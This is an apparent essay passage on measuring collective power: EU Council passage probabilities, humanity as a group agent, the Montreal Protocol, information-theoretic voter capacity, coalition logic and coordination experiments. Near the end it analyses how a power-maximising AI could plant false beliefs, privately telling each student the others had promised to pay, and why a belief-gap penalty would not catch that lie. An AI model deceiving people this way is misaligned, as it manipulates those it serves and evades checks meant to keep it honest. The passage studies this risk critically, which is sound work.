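Economists have applied the measure most fully to the Council of Ministers, in which EU governments vote on laws. In the original Council of six, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A motion needed 12 of the 17 votes. It passed if all three large states supported it (8 combinations of yes and no votes), or if exactly two of them did along with both Belgium and the Netherlands (6 more). A motion therefore passed in 14 of the 64 possible combinations, or 21.9%. Luxembourg could never be pivotal, because the other states all had even numbers of votes, which could not add up to 11.

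Baldwin and Widgren (2003), in *The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma*, give this share, which they call the passage probability, for later Councils:

| Council | Share of combinations that pass a motion |
|---|---|
| 6 members | 21.9% |
| 9 members | 14.7% |
| 10 members | 13.7% |
| 12 members | 9.8% |
| 15 members | 7.8% |
| 27 members, old rules extended | 2.5% |
| 27 members, Treaty of Nice | 2.1% |
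| 27 members, draft constitution of 2003 | 21.9% |

The figure falls with enlargement because the Council requires much more than half the votes. As a group grows, random votes split more evenly, so large majorities become rarer. Baldwin and Widgren point out that size hardly matters under a simple majority, because for each combination of votes that passes a motion, the opposite combination blocks it.

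Small changes in the threshold have large effects. In a Council of 27, a rule requiring half the members and half the population gives 35.8%. Raising both thresholds to 60% lowers the figure to 8.5%, and raising them to 70% lowers it to 1.6%. The Lisbon Treaty set them at 55% of the members and 65% of the population, which gives about 13%. Felsenthal and Machover (2007), in *Analysis of QM Rule adopted by the Council of the European Union*, note that governments had agreed on essentially the same rule in 2004.

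Baldwin and Widgren expected the Nice rules to cause "decision-making paralysis", but the Council went on passing laws for the ten years or so that the rules applied. This limits what one can infer from the calculation, though it doesn't refute it. The Commission doesn't propose laws at random, governments bargain over a text until enough of them can accept it, and those with similar politics tend to vote together. Baldwin and Widgren themselves call the measure crude and its exact value meaningless, but it is better evidence about the direction of change. By this measure, the EU gained members and resources while losing some of its ability to decide how to use them, which a count of member states' individual powers might easily miss.

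A group may want motions to be hard to pass. In 1996 and again in 2000, EU governments considered and rejected a rule that would have required the support of only half the members and half the population. Baldwin and Widgren suggest that some governments may have found the rule too efficient, because the Commission, which drafts the proposals, can choose among more winning coalitions when motions pass easily.

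### Whether humanity can decide anything

None of these measures applies to humanity as a whole, because humanity has no decision rule. The United Nations comes closest to supplying one, but most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind states on matters of peace and security, but any one of five governments can block its decisions.

Humanity also does badly on Pettit's test. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in ten years. Some governments would probably try to deflect it, perhaps together, and they might succeed. But humanity isn't organised in a way that determines who would decide, what they would try, or what would happen if two governments chose incompatible plans. Like the people on the beach, the governments would have to work it out then.

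Some might answer that humanity acts through its states, since nearly everyone lives in one. This assumes that a whole population does what its state does, a claim that is uncertain for democracies and even weaker for dictatorships. In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith consider whether a democracy's population signs a treaty or wages a war when its government does. They suggest that the answer varies between democracies, depending on how much control the population has over the state, how unified it is and how much influence its individual members have.

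### The Montreal Protocol

The best evidence that humanity can sometimes act as one agent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its 198 parties include every member state of the United Nations. They have ended almost all production of the chemicals the treaty originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to close in the 2060s.

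An outcome like this could have come from simple joint action, with many governments, like the rescuers on the beach, happening to want the same thing at once. Some evidence supports this. American officials estimated in the 1980s that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, and manufacturers were developing substitutes.

The treaty's procedures are evidence against that reading. The parties can tighten the limits on any chemical already on the list. They try to reach consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them. The original treaty would only have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed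 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Expert panels report regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on possible substitutes, and a shared fund helps poorer countries pay for the change.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have something like beliefs, aims and a capacity to act on them, and they have changed their plans as the evidence changed. They also share a source of observations, which humanity generally lacks. In 2018, atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about two years emissions had fallen again.

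Coleman's measure also fits the Protocol poorly. If all 198 parties voted at random, the chance of a two-thirds majority would be less than two in a million. Yet the parties have repeatedly tightened the limits by consensus. The measure assumes that votes are independent, which isn't even roughly true of governments that share a problem and negotiate before they decide.

The Protocol still falls short of making humanity a group agent. Its members are states and the EU, and any of them can withdraw. To add new chemicals, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only those that ratify it. In 2016 they amended it to cover hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and warm the climate without harming the ozone layer. This extended the treaty's purpose only to a closely related problem, and nobody could use the Protocol to settle a border dispute or regulate a new weapon.

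It seems best to say that the parties to the Montreal Protocol form a group agent with a narrow purpose, and that humanity has control over ozone-destroying chemicals to the extent that the parties act on its behalf. On the view that only organised groups have control, humanity then has much less control over climate change. The parties to the 1992 UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for most substantive decisions, so they proceed by consensus, which lets a few determined governments hold up the rest.

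### Duties for a group that does not yet exist

Some philosophers argue that humanity matters as a group even where it has no such treaty. Bill Wringe holds that the world's population as a whole can have obligations, for example to see that everyone's basic needs are met. To the objection that only agents can have obligations, he replies that an obligation needs agents who can respond to it, but they need not be the group that has it. Individuals can respond by doing their part and by helping to build institutions that would do the rest.

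Elizabeth Cripps relaxes the requirements for being a group. For Cripps, people form a collectivity if they depend on one another to secure a shared goal or a fundamental interest, whether or not they realise it. Everyone who needs a stable climate could belong to such a collectivity. Cripps also argues that people may have a duty to organise themselves if together they could prevent serious harm with only a modest sacrifice from each.

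If a group can be obliged to do only what it is able to do, these arguments imply that humanity has abilities before it has any procedure for using them. An advocate of the organised-group view can accept this and still deny that humanity has control, because Wringe and Cripps need only the claim that many people are able to become organised. The people on the beach had that ability before they formed their chain. It is also disputed whether a group's power includes strategies that it has but cannot find.

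Potential agency also depends on how much time there is. Strangers on a beach can organise a rescue in a minute or two. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and governments took 13 years to sign the Montreal Protocol and another 22 to bring in every UN member state. Ozone loss was slow enough to allow this. When a danger leaves only a few years, humanity's control depends much more on the institutions that already exist than on what it could eventually organise.

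## Can collective control fall when no individual's options shrink?

Institutions give people collective control only as long as the institutions' decisions affect what happens. A parliament could go on voting after its votes had stopped making any difference, while the people who elected it kept the same choices in their own lives. If a group can lose control this way without any member losing power, individualism about collective power is false. Small examples are enough to test whether it can. The figures for switches and votes below are original calculations from the definitions of capacity, except where a source is named.

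### Rewiring two lamps into one

Suppose Anna's switch and Ben's switch each control a separate lamp. An electrician replaces the two lamps with a single lamp that lights only if the switches' settings differ. Their joint capacity falls from 2 bits to 1. Their total capacity falls by the same amount, so coordination does not explain the loss.

How much each of them loses depends on what we assume about the other. If each knows that the other will leave the switch alone, both have 1 bit before and after the change, so neither loses anything, although the pair has lost half its capacity. If each assumes that the other decides by a hidden coin toss, both fall from 1 bit to 0.

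There are cases in between. If Ben's switch is up with probability q and Anna can't see it, her capacity over the single lamp is 1 − h(q), where h is again the information in the toss of a biased coin. If Ben has his switch up nine times in ten, her capacity is 0.53 bits.

The pair can lose control without either member losing any, even on the coin-tossing assumption. An individualist might prefer that assumption because, on it, the members did lose something when the pair did in the earlier case. Suppose the electrician now cuts the wire to the single lamp, so that it stays dark. The pair loses its last bit, but if each member expects the other to toss a coin, neither loses anything, because both already had 0 bits.

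| Wiring | Joint capacity (bits) | Each person, if the other stays put | Each person, if the other tosses an unseen coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate lamps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One lamp, lit if the settings differ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One lamp, wire cut | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recording both figures for each person would catch both changes, but it doesn't always work. Suppose a third person, Dan, also has a switch. One lamp lights if Anna's and Ben's settings differ, and another lights if Ben's and Dan's differ. The three can produce all four combinations of lamps, so they have 2 bits. The electrician then replaces both lamps with one that lights if an odd number of the three switches are up, which leaves 1 bit. Before and after the replacement, each person has 1 bit if the other two leave their switches alone and 0 bits if the other two set theirs by unseen coin tosses, so neither figure shows that the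 group has lost half its capacity.

The difference still shows up under the right assumption. If Ben stays put while Dan tosses a coin, Anna has 1 bit with the two lamps and 0 with the one. But to be sure of catching every such change, one would have to list the results each person could bring about for every combination of the others' actions, and that list would be a complete description of what the group can do together.

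### A vote that stops counting

The two-lamp case may seem contrived, so consider 101 people who decide a question by majority vote. Together, their votes have a capacity of 1 bit over the result. If officials start deciding the question themselves but still collect the votes, that capacity falls to 0. Joint capacity falls similarly in Cohen's room, while each prisoner still has 1 bit.

If a voter treats the other 100 people as tossing fair coins, she affects the result only when they split 50–50. The probability of that is

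$$\psi=\binom{100}{50}\Big/2^{100}\approx 0.080$$

A motion therefore passes 54% of the time if she votes for it and 46% of the time if she votes against it. Her capacity is

$$1-h\!\left(\tfrac{1+\psi}{2}\right)\approx\frac{\psi^2}{2\ln 2}\approx 0.0046\text{ bits}$$

She loses this amount when the officials take over. The losses of all 101 voters add up to about 0.46 bits, less than half of what the group loses.

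The gap persists in larger groups. With n voters, ψ is close to √(2/πn), so each voter loses about 1/(πn ln 2) bits, and the sum of these losses approaches 1/(π ln 2), or 0.459 bits. If eight billion people voted, each would lose about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ bits, while humanity would lose one bit.

The figures change if a voter knows how everyone else has voted. Suppose 60 people vote yes and 41 vote no. Nobody could have changed the result alone, so everyone had 0 bits before the officials took over and has 0 bits afterwards. The same is true of every result except 51–50, and those other results make up 84% of all possible combinations of votes. In a 51–50 vote, each of the 51 people on the winning side loses a full bit.

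*Voting power* (2010) draws a similar distinction using information theory. It defines a voter's "informativeness" as the average amount of uncertainty about the result that her vote alone removes, and her "control" as the average amount that remains once everyone else has voted. If 101 voters each decide by tossing a fair coin, each voter's informativeness is 0.0046 bits and her control is 0.080 bits.

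| How one treats the other 100 votes | Loss per voter (bits) | Sum of losses (bits) | Group's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins, unseen | 0.0046 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Fair coins, seen (on average) | 0.080 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Known, in a 60–41 vote | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Known, in a 51–50 vote | 1 for the winners, 0 for the rest | 51 | 1 |

### Why the sums don't match

Imagine a clerk who opens the 101 ballots one at a time. The first tells her 0.0046 bits about the result, and the last tells her 0.080 bits on average. Because the ballots together settle the result, everything she learns adds up to exactly 1 bit:

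$$I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(X_i;Y\mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})$$

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the votes in the order she opens them, and Y is the result. Treating the other votes as unseen coin flips counts every ballot as if it were opened first, and treating them as known counts every ballot as if it were opened last. Neither sum has to equal 1. With the lamp that lights if the settings differ, an observer learns nothing from the first setting about whether the lamp is lit, but can work it out once she sees the second.

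One could average each voter's contribution over all the orders in which the clerk might open the ballots. Each voter would then have 1/101 of a bit, Anna and Ben would have half a bit each, and the shares would add up to each group's total. But calculating these shares requires knowing how all the actions combine. The shares divide up the group's power, so they can't show that this power comes from something more basic in its members.

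Individual empowerment can also change while the group's stays the same. If Ben sets his switch by tossing a coin, letting Anna see it before she sets hers raises her empowerment over the single lamp from 0 bits to 1, while the joint capacity stays at 1 bit. If a society's members became easier to predict, their individual empowerment might therefore rise without their being able to do anything new together.

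The behaviour of others makes a large difference in simulations too. In later experiments by Yang and colleagues, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective, even when the layouts stayed the same.

### How people actually vote

Bovens and Beisbart (2007) call the assumption that votes are fair coin tosses the Bernoulli model. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested it against American and European elections. Under this model, the chance of casting a decisive vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In the election data, it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, because close results in large electorates were far rarer than the model predicts.

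This makes the individual losses much smaller. If the share voting yes is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, the formula that Gelman and colleagues use gives each of n voters a chance of about 5/n of being decisive. With eight billion voters, each would lose about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits if officials began to ignore the vote. These losses would total about two billionths of a bit, while humanity would still lose a whole bit.

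### Whether a tiny loss is enough

Individualists can reply that the members' losses need not add up to the group's, as long as the group's power cannot change unless some member's power does. If the others toss coins, the ignored vote does not refute this claim, because a loss of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ bits is not zero. The reply does not work for the lamp whose wire the electrician cut, because each person's loss there is exactly zero under the same assumption.

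Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) offer a stronger defence in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, arguing that a vote can help to cause a result without being decisive. In a 3–0 vote no single voter is decisive, but if any one of the three had voted the other way, the remaining two would each have been decisive. Each voter would be decisive in two of these three variations, so Abizadeh and Vetta give each a partial efficacy of ⅔. They also follow Jonathan Schaffer in rejecting the idea that a collective could have causal powers when none of its members plays a causal role.

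If a group can change a result by changing several votes, and its members change them one at a time, the result flips at some step, and whoever acts at that step is pivotal. So a group that controls a definite result can't lose all of that control unless some member loses an ability she would have had in some circumstances. But it can lose part of its control without this happening. Anna, Ben and Dan lost part of their collective control, yet each of them can still choose between two results for every setting of the other two switches.

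On Abizadeh and Vetta's measure, a voter's average loss of efficacy when officials ignore the vote is about one half, even among eight billion voters. In a group of 101, for example, if k people vote for the winning side, each of them has an efficacy of 51/k, and those on the losing side have none. The average over all combinations of votes is 51/101. The total for humanity is about four billion for a single yes-or-no question. This measure shows that everyone has lost something, but it is no better as a guide to how much the group has lost.

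The size of the individual losses matters when someone has to weigh them against gains. Suppose humanity loses its vote on a question of war and peace, and one person gets a new lamp with its own switch. If everyone treats the other voters' choices as coin flips, losing the vote lowers the plain sum of individual capacities by 0.46 bits and the lamp raises it by 1 bit, so the sum rises by 0.54 bits.

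Heitzig and Potham's aggregate is designed to protect the weak, but it does little better here. If everyone starts with equal power, measured as capacity, one new lamp offsets the loss of the vote when ξ, their measure of aversion to inequality, is 1. Even when ξ is 33, eleven new lamps are enough. Aversion to inequality doesn't solve the problem because losing the vote affects everyone equally and almost imperceptibly. Counting attainable goals instead of distinguishable results would change these figures.

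### Five voters who are never pivotal

The individual losses can also be exactly zero in an ordinary majority vote. Machover (2007), in *Discussion topic*, gives an example he credits to George Wilmers. Five people vote by simple majority. Their opinions are correlated so that they never split 3–2, and the other 12 combinations of votes are equally likely.

No voter in this group is ever pivotal, so each has 0 bits of individual capacity, whether or not she knows how the others will vote. If officials began to ignore the votes, no individual would lose any capacity. But the group would lose one bit, because its votes had always decided the result and half of the motions had passed. Machover calls it absurd to say that all five voters are powerless, and suggests that the usual concept of power may be "in some sense too individualistic".

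A single vote in this example is still good evidence of the result, providing 0.35 bits of information about whether the motion passed. But this is because the voters have similar opinions, not because any one of them has influence. If one voter changed her vote and the others kept theirs, the result would be the same.

Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, responds by measuring the power of groups within the electorate. A group's power is the probability that its members could have reversed the result by voting differently. In Wilmers's example, any two of the five voters have a power of 0.5 together, although each has none alone. Beisbart also defines an individual's power in terms of groups. A voter's power of rank 2 is the probability that she and one other voter could have reversed the result, her power of rank 3 is the probability that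 she and two others could have, and so on. Each voter in the example has a power of 0 at rank 1, ⅔ at rank 2 and 1 at rank 3.

All these powers fall to 0 when officials ignore the votes, so this is a better way for an individualist to describe the loss. It also fits how people think about influence, since a voter who dislikes a likely result will wonder how many others she would have to persuade. But power of rank 2 is an ability two people have together, and Beisbart credits it to each of them. An individualist who relies on it includes facts about joint action in the description of each person.

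The answer depends on what counts as an individual's options. If they include only what she can do alone, given how others behave, a group can lose control while nobody's options shrink. If they also include what she could do with others' cooperation, a loss of collective control will usually shrink them too, but then individualism is no longer a very informative account of where a group's power comes from.

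### Two pendulums and a tendon

In all these examples, someone has to choose an assumption about how the others behave, but the equilibrium method of Shah and colleagues supplies one. They use an interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver, because each of their agents tries to control only its own future. Capdepuy and colleagues use a multiple-access channel instead.

Exact capacities are hard to calculate for moving bodies, so the method uses an approximation. It calculates how small pushes would change the motion that would otherwise occur, and gives each agent a limited amount of force and a slightly noisy sensor. It then adjusts each agent's pattern of pushes in turn, treating the other agents as noise, until it reaches an equilibrium, which determines how empowered each agent is. Each agent then chooses the movement that leads to the most empowerment for itself,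 assuming that the others do nothing.

Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge, and joined their tips with an elastic tendon. Each agent controlled one pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could reach the upright position together. Each agent then had high empowerment, though generally less than the dominant agent had when the motors were unequal.

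In another version, the agent on the right tried to raise the left agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum could then reach the upright position with a motor too weak to get it there alone. So how much one agent can do depends heavily on the other's goal, even when the motors and the tendon are the same.

### A flock that splits in two

The larger simulation had 125 agents moving at constant speed across a surface whose opposite edges join up. A built-in rule, which the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced in 1995, turned each agent towards the average direction of its neighbours. Each agent could also steer, and its sensor registered only its own heading.

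When the agents did not steer, the rule soon had nearly all of them moving in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell steadily as they lined up. When each agent steered to raise its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher, and the flock never settled on a common direction. It formed a band of two streams moving in opposite directions.

Shah and colleagues also ran a flock of 100 agents in which 99 steered to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose. The leader moved against the rest of the flock, while the other agents lined up with one another and gave up much of their freedom to choose a direction.

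These results are good evidence that moving in a common direction can reduce individuals' control over their own movements. Shah and colleagues did not measure the capacity of all the agents' actions together, so we can't tell from these results whether the aligned flock gained collective control. A group can also share a direction without having chosen it. The agents that didn't steer ended up moving the same way because of where they started and the alignment rule.

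An aligned flock may keep a good deal of joint capacity. The rule pulls an agent back if it turns away from its neighbours, but it would not stop all of them from turning left together, since they would still be parallel. If so, individual control fell in this flock while the agents kept joint control over their shared direction, which is the reverse of what happens when officials ignore a vote.

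Agents that try to keep their options open can stay together. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated agents that moved to maximize the number of different views they could have a few steps later. The agents had no rule for lining up, but they formed a tight flock with an alignment of about 0.98, where 1 means that all move in exactly the same direction.

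Charlesworth and Turner call each agent's assumption about how the others will move "a key ingredient" of their model. In the simplest version, each agent expects the others to keep going straight, which is nearly true once the flock has aligned. In other versions, Charlesworth and Turner adjusted the expected degree of alignment until it matched the alignment that emerged.

Shah and colleagues suggest that what the agents sense matters. In Charlesworth and Turner's model, an agent sees the others around it, so staying near them gives it more possible views. An agent that senses only its own heading doesn't have this reason to stay with the group. The models also differ in other ways, such as how the agents move and whether they are built to line up, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the contrast comes from the sensors.

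Unlike the agents in the flock, people can see where the group is going, care about whether it gets there, and talk about changing course. Someone who votes with a large majority can vote against it next time, whereas an agent in the flock that turns away gets pulled back by its neighbours. The nearest human equivalent is probably a dense crowd leaving a stadium, in which anyone who tries to turn round gets carried along. The flock therefore doesn't show that people who want more control over their lives will resist agreement.

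## Does a failure to coordinate count as a loss of power?

People often want to act together but fail to. Suppose ten people each press a red or a green button without seeing one another, and all win a prize if they all press the same colour. If they have arranged nothing beforehand and each is equally likely to press either button, they win about 0.2% of the time, because 2 of the 1,024 possible combinations win.

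On one view, these ten people have the power to win, because some combinations of button presses would win and nobody is stopping them from pressing those buttons. If they lose, they have failed to use a power they had. On the opposing view, a group has only the power it can organise itself to use, so these people, who win 0.2% of the time, have almost none.

The answer greatly affects any measure of humanity's power. Some combination of everyone's actions would end all wars within a week. If that combination counts, humanity has the power to end war now and would keep it even if all governments stopped trusting each other. If it doesn't count, a collapse of trust could be an enormous loss of power, even though each government could still do as much on its own as before.

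Channel capacity supports the first view. Nine people could always press red while the tenth presses whichever colour she likes, so the ten have a full bit of control over whether they win. This holds for joint capacity and also for total capacity, where members choose independently.

### Having a winning plan and knowing which plan to follow

Logicians have studied a similar question, partly because engineers need to know what the components of a computer system can guarantee. Marc Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) sets out coalition logic, in which the formula [C]φ means that the members of group C have a combination of actions that makes φ true at the next step, whatever everyone else does. Alternating-time temporal logic (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) extends this to strategies over many steps. In both logics the ten people can win, because pressing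 red together guarantees it.

These logics are especially generous to a group that contains everybody. One of Pauly's axioms is

$$\neg[\varnothing]\neg\varphi\rightarrow[N]\varphi$$

Here ∅ is the empty group and N is the group of all agents. The axiom means that the agents can together bring about φ unless φ is ruled out no matter what anyone does. If the agents in the model are all the people alive, humanity can bring about anything that could happen. One can weaken this result by counting nature as another agent, but not by making people worse at cooperating.

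The basic versions of these logics also ignore what the members know. Someone facing a locked safe may know that some code opens it without knowing which. She could press the keys for any code, including the right one, yet most people would say that she can't open the safe. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004), in *Agents that Know How to Play*, therefore distinguish knowing that a winning strategy exists from knowing that a particular strategy wins. For a group, one also has to decide who needs the knowledge. It might be enough for one member to have it and instruct the rest, or for the members to work it out by pooling what they know. A stricter condition is common knowledge, in which everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

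But the ten people satisfy even that condition. They have common knowledge that pressing red together wins, but pressing green together also wins, and nobody knows which the others will choose. *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* (Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, 2007) addresses this problem. Roughly, each member discards strategies that she has reason to reject, given what the others might sensibly do. The team is able to reach its goal only if every combination of the remaining strategies reaches it. The ten people fail this test, but they would pass it if the green buttons were broken. So on this account, removing an option can give a group a power it lacked, which can't happen in coalition logic or with channel capacity.

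Peter Hawke argues in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (2017) that coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic apparently depend on a coalition's members being able to communicate reliably. That assumption is reasonable for parts of one company's software but much less so for eight billion people.

### Teams that cannot share a coin toss

Game theorists have a more exact way to describe a team whose members can make a plan but cannot communicate while carrying it out. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, consider a team whose members all receive the same payoff, u, and who face a single opponent. The team-maxmin value is

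$$v=\max_{p_1,\dots,p_n}\ \min_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(a_1,\dots,a_n,b)\right]$$

Each p is one member's pattern of play, such as "press red half the time", and the members must randomize independently. The opponent's action is b. The team picks the patterns that give it the best result when the opponent chooses the b that is worst for the team.

Suppose an opponent also presses a button, and the ten people win only if they all press one colour and the opponent presses the other. The opponent may know their plan but not how any coin lands. If the ten can all see one coin that the opponent can't, they can let it choose the colour and win half the time. If each has to toss a separate coin, the best chance of winning they can guarantee is 1/1,024. Without the shared coin, the same ten people with the same buttons are 512 times less likely to win.

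| Joint strategies admitted | Chance of winning with no opponent | Chance of winning against the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including a shared coin toss | 1 | 1/2 |
| Planned together, carried out independently | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| No plan, each person tosses a coin | 2/1,024 | 1/1,024 |

Joint capacity allows the strategies in the top row, while total capacity and the team-maxmin value allow those in the middle row. Von Stengel and Koller prove that a team-maxmin plan is always part of a Nash equilibrium, so no member acting alone could improve the result by departing from it. This explains why a team would stick to such a plan, but not how it would find one. With no opponent, the team-maxmin value is 1 because the formula allows the team to agree on red beforehand.

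The bottom row probably understates how well real people would do. Thomas Schelling reported in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that when he asked people to name heads or tails, hoping to match an unseen partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. If the buttons were labelled heads and tails and ten people chose in those proportions, they would win about 21% of the time. That is about a hundred times as often as if they tossed coins, and it requires no conversation, only a shared habit of saying "heads" first. A measure of usable power has to include habits like this, which makes it much harder to calculate than a measure based only on what the buttons do.

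### What would happen if everyone wanted it

The same difficulty arises in the philosophy of power. In *Toward a Theory of Social Power* (1972), Alvin Goldman analyses power by asking what would happen if people wanted a given outcome. For a group, the natural question is whether the outcome would occur if all its members wanted it.

By this test, the ten people lack the power to win, since they all want to win and almost always lose. But if they all wanted everyone to press red, each of them would press red. So they have the power to make everyone press red, and likewise green, but not the power to make everyone press the same colour. This contradicts coalition logic, in which anyone who can guarantee an outcome can also guarantee whatever follows from it. It still seems a fair description of the ten people, because only the more specific wish tells each of them which button to press.

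Peter Morriss, in *Power* (1987), distinguishes epistemic ability, which requires knowing what to do, from non-epistemic ability, which doesn't. He argues that the right concept depends on why we are asking. We might want to know what people could do to us, whom to hold responsible, or how good a society is for those who live in it. A general who is planning for the worst should consider every combination of enemy actions, including ones the enemy is unlikely to find. It would be unfair to blame the ten people for losing unless they had a chance to talk first. Someone judging whether a society gives its citizens control over their lives should look at what those citizens can get when they try.

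The last of these purposes is closest to the worry about humanity losing control, which is a reason to count a failure to coordinate as a lack of power. Keith Dowding argues in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991) that a group may be powerless because of its own collective action problems, even if no one else has power over it. He calls it the "blame fallacy" to assume that if some people are powerless, somebody else must be responsible.

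Not every failure to act together is a lack of power. Five housemates who never clean the kitchen are able to clean it but don't care enough, since they would clean it by evening if each were promised a thousand euros. The ten people at the buttons, however, would still lose about 99.8% of the time even if the prize were a million. Usable power should therefore depend on what the members would achieve if they all wanted the result badly enough, given their actual means of reaching and keeping an agreement.

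### Groups that could save their money and did not

Experiments with real money show how hard this test can be to apply. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they all risked losing it. The students could see what others had paid after each round, but they could not talk.

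Every group could reach the target if each member paid €2 a round. The researchers varied only the risk of losing the rest, with ten groups at each level. The last two columns are simple expected values:

| Risk of loss if the group misses the target | Groups that reached it | Each keeps if all pay half | Each expects to keep if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
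| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The fall from five successes to none does not show that the groups lost any power. When the risk was 10%, the students did better on average by keeping their money, so they had little reason to use the power they had. In the five groups that failed when the risk was 90%, by contrast, the students stood to gain a great deal from reaching the target, and paying an equal share was an obvious plan, but they had no assurance that the others would keep paying.

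In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Tavoni and colleagues (2011) tested whether communication would help. They used the same €40 and the same target, with the risk always at 50%. Five of ten groups succeeded without communication, and seven of ten did when members could announce how much they intended to pay. When some members started with less money than others, two of ten groups succeeded without announcements and six of ten with them. The announcements were not binding and did not change the money or the stakes, so any improvement came from better coordination. But with only ten groups in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between two and six about 17% of the time.

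Uncertainty can damage cooperation more than a low risk of loss does. *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, and every chip paid in also earned each player €0.05. If the group paid in fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Players could propose targets and make nonbinding pledges. About eight in ten groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, contributions collapsed and practically no group avoided the loss.

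This happens because one more chip is worth much less to its owner when the threshold is uncertain. When the group knows it needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the next chip saves its owner €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, a chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its owner, plus the €0.05 it earns her. She would give up €1 to get €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would all gain if everyone paid.

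They could still have made themselves completely safe. Paying in all 200 chips would have cost each player €11 and earned each of them €10, so for a net €1 everyone could have avoided losing €15. The players knew which plan would work, had a chance to discuss it, and would all have been better off for it. Even so, uncertainty seems to have taken away a usable power, because it left each group without a plan that its members had reason to keep. To get the power back, they would have needed a way to enforce the pledges. Someone who thinks that a group has every power its members' actions could realise would say instead that these groups had the power to save themselves and didn't use it, but that seems less accurate.

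Each player did freely choose to hold back, as a defender of the opposite view could reply, but she chose only what to do with her own chips, and no player could choose the result. The housemates with the dirty kitchen are different, since a large enough reward for each of them solves the problem. Raising the loss also helps in the chip game, but the loss has to reach about €95 before a €1 chip is worth its price to the player who pays for it.

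Narrowing the uncertainty can have the same effect. With a loss of €15, the chip is worth its price only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found a similar divide in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow, but failure was nearly inevitable when it was wide. Better measurements could therefore let a group do more, even if they gave nobody a new option.

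### An AI system that makes people trust one another

Heitzig and Potham's measure already treats poor coordination as a lack of power. It relies on a model of how people actually behave, so a combination of actions that would achieve a goal adds almost nothing to their measured power if they are very unlikely to choose it. An AI system that maximised the measure would have a reason to help people coordinate, and Heitzig and Potham expect it to provide useful information, moderate conflicts fairly and follow social norms.

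Heitzig and Potham warn that the system might also give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. They expect this in coordination games and dilemmas where the best outcome for everyone is far from anything people would settle into by themselves.

In the students' game at 90% risk, for example, a system could privately tell each of the six that the other five have promised to pay their share, though none of them has. Each would then think that the group will reach its target only if she pays her own share, so all six would pay and the group would reach it.

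Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what its own model predicts. The penalty would not prevent this lie. Once all six students expect the others to pay, they do pay, so their expectations match the prediction even though the story about promises was false. The penalty would work better in the chip game with an unknown threshold, where the system might persuade each player that the others will match whatever she pays. If the others would not respond to her payments, her belief is false, and the system incurs the penalty for as long as she holds it. Even then, the penalty deters the lie only if it outweighs the power that the lie creates.

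Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such manipulation is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power by their measure. But the six students coordinate only because the system chose to tell them that story. It is therefore doubtful that the extra power is theirs, and the same doubt applies when any group coordinates on a signal from outside.

Joint capacity doesn't depend on what people believe about one another, so it gives an AI system no such incentive. A system that maximised joint capacity would also have no incentive to help people build honest trust in each other.

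### Slowing AI development

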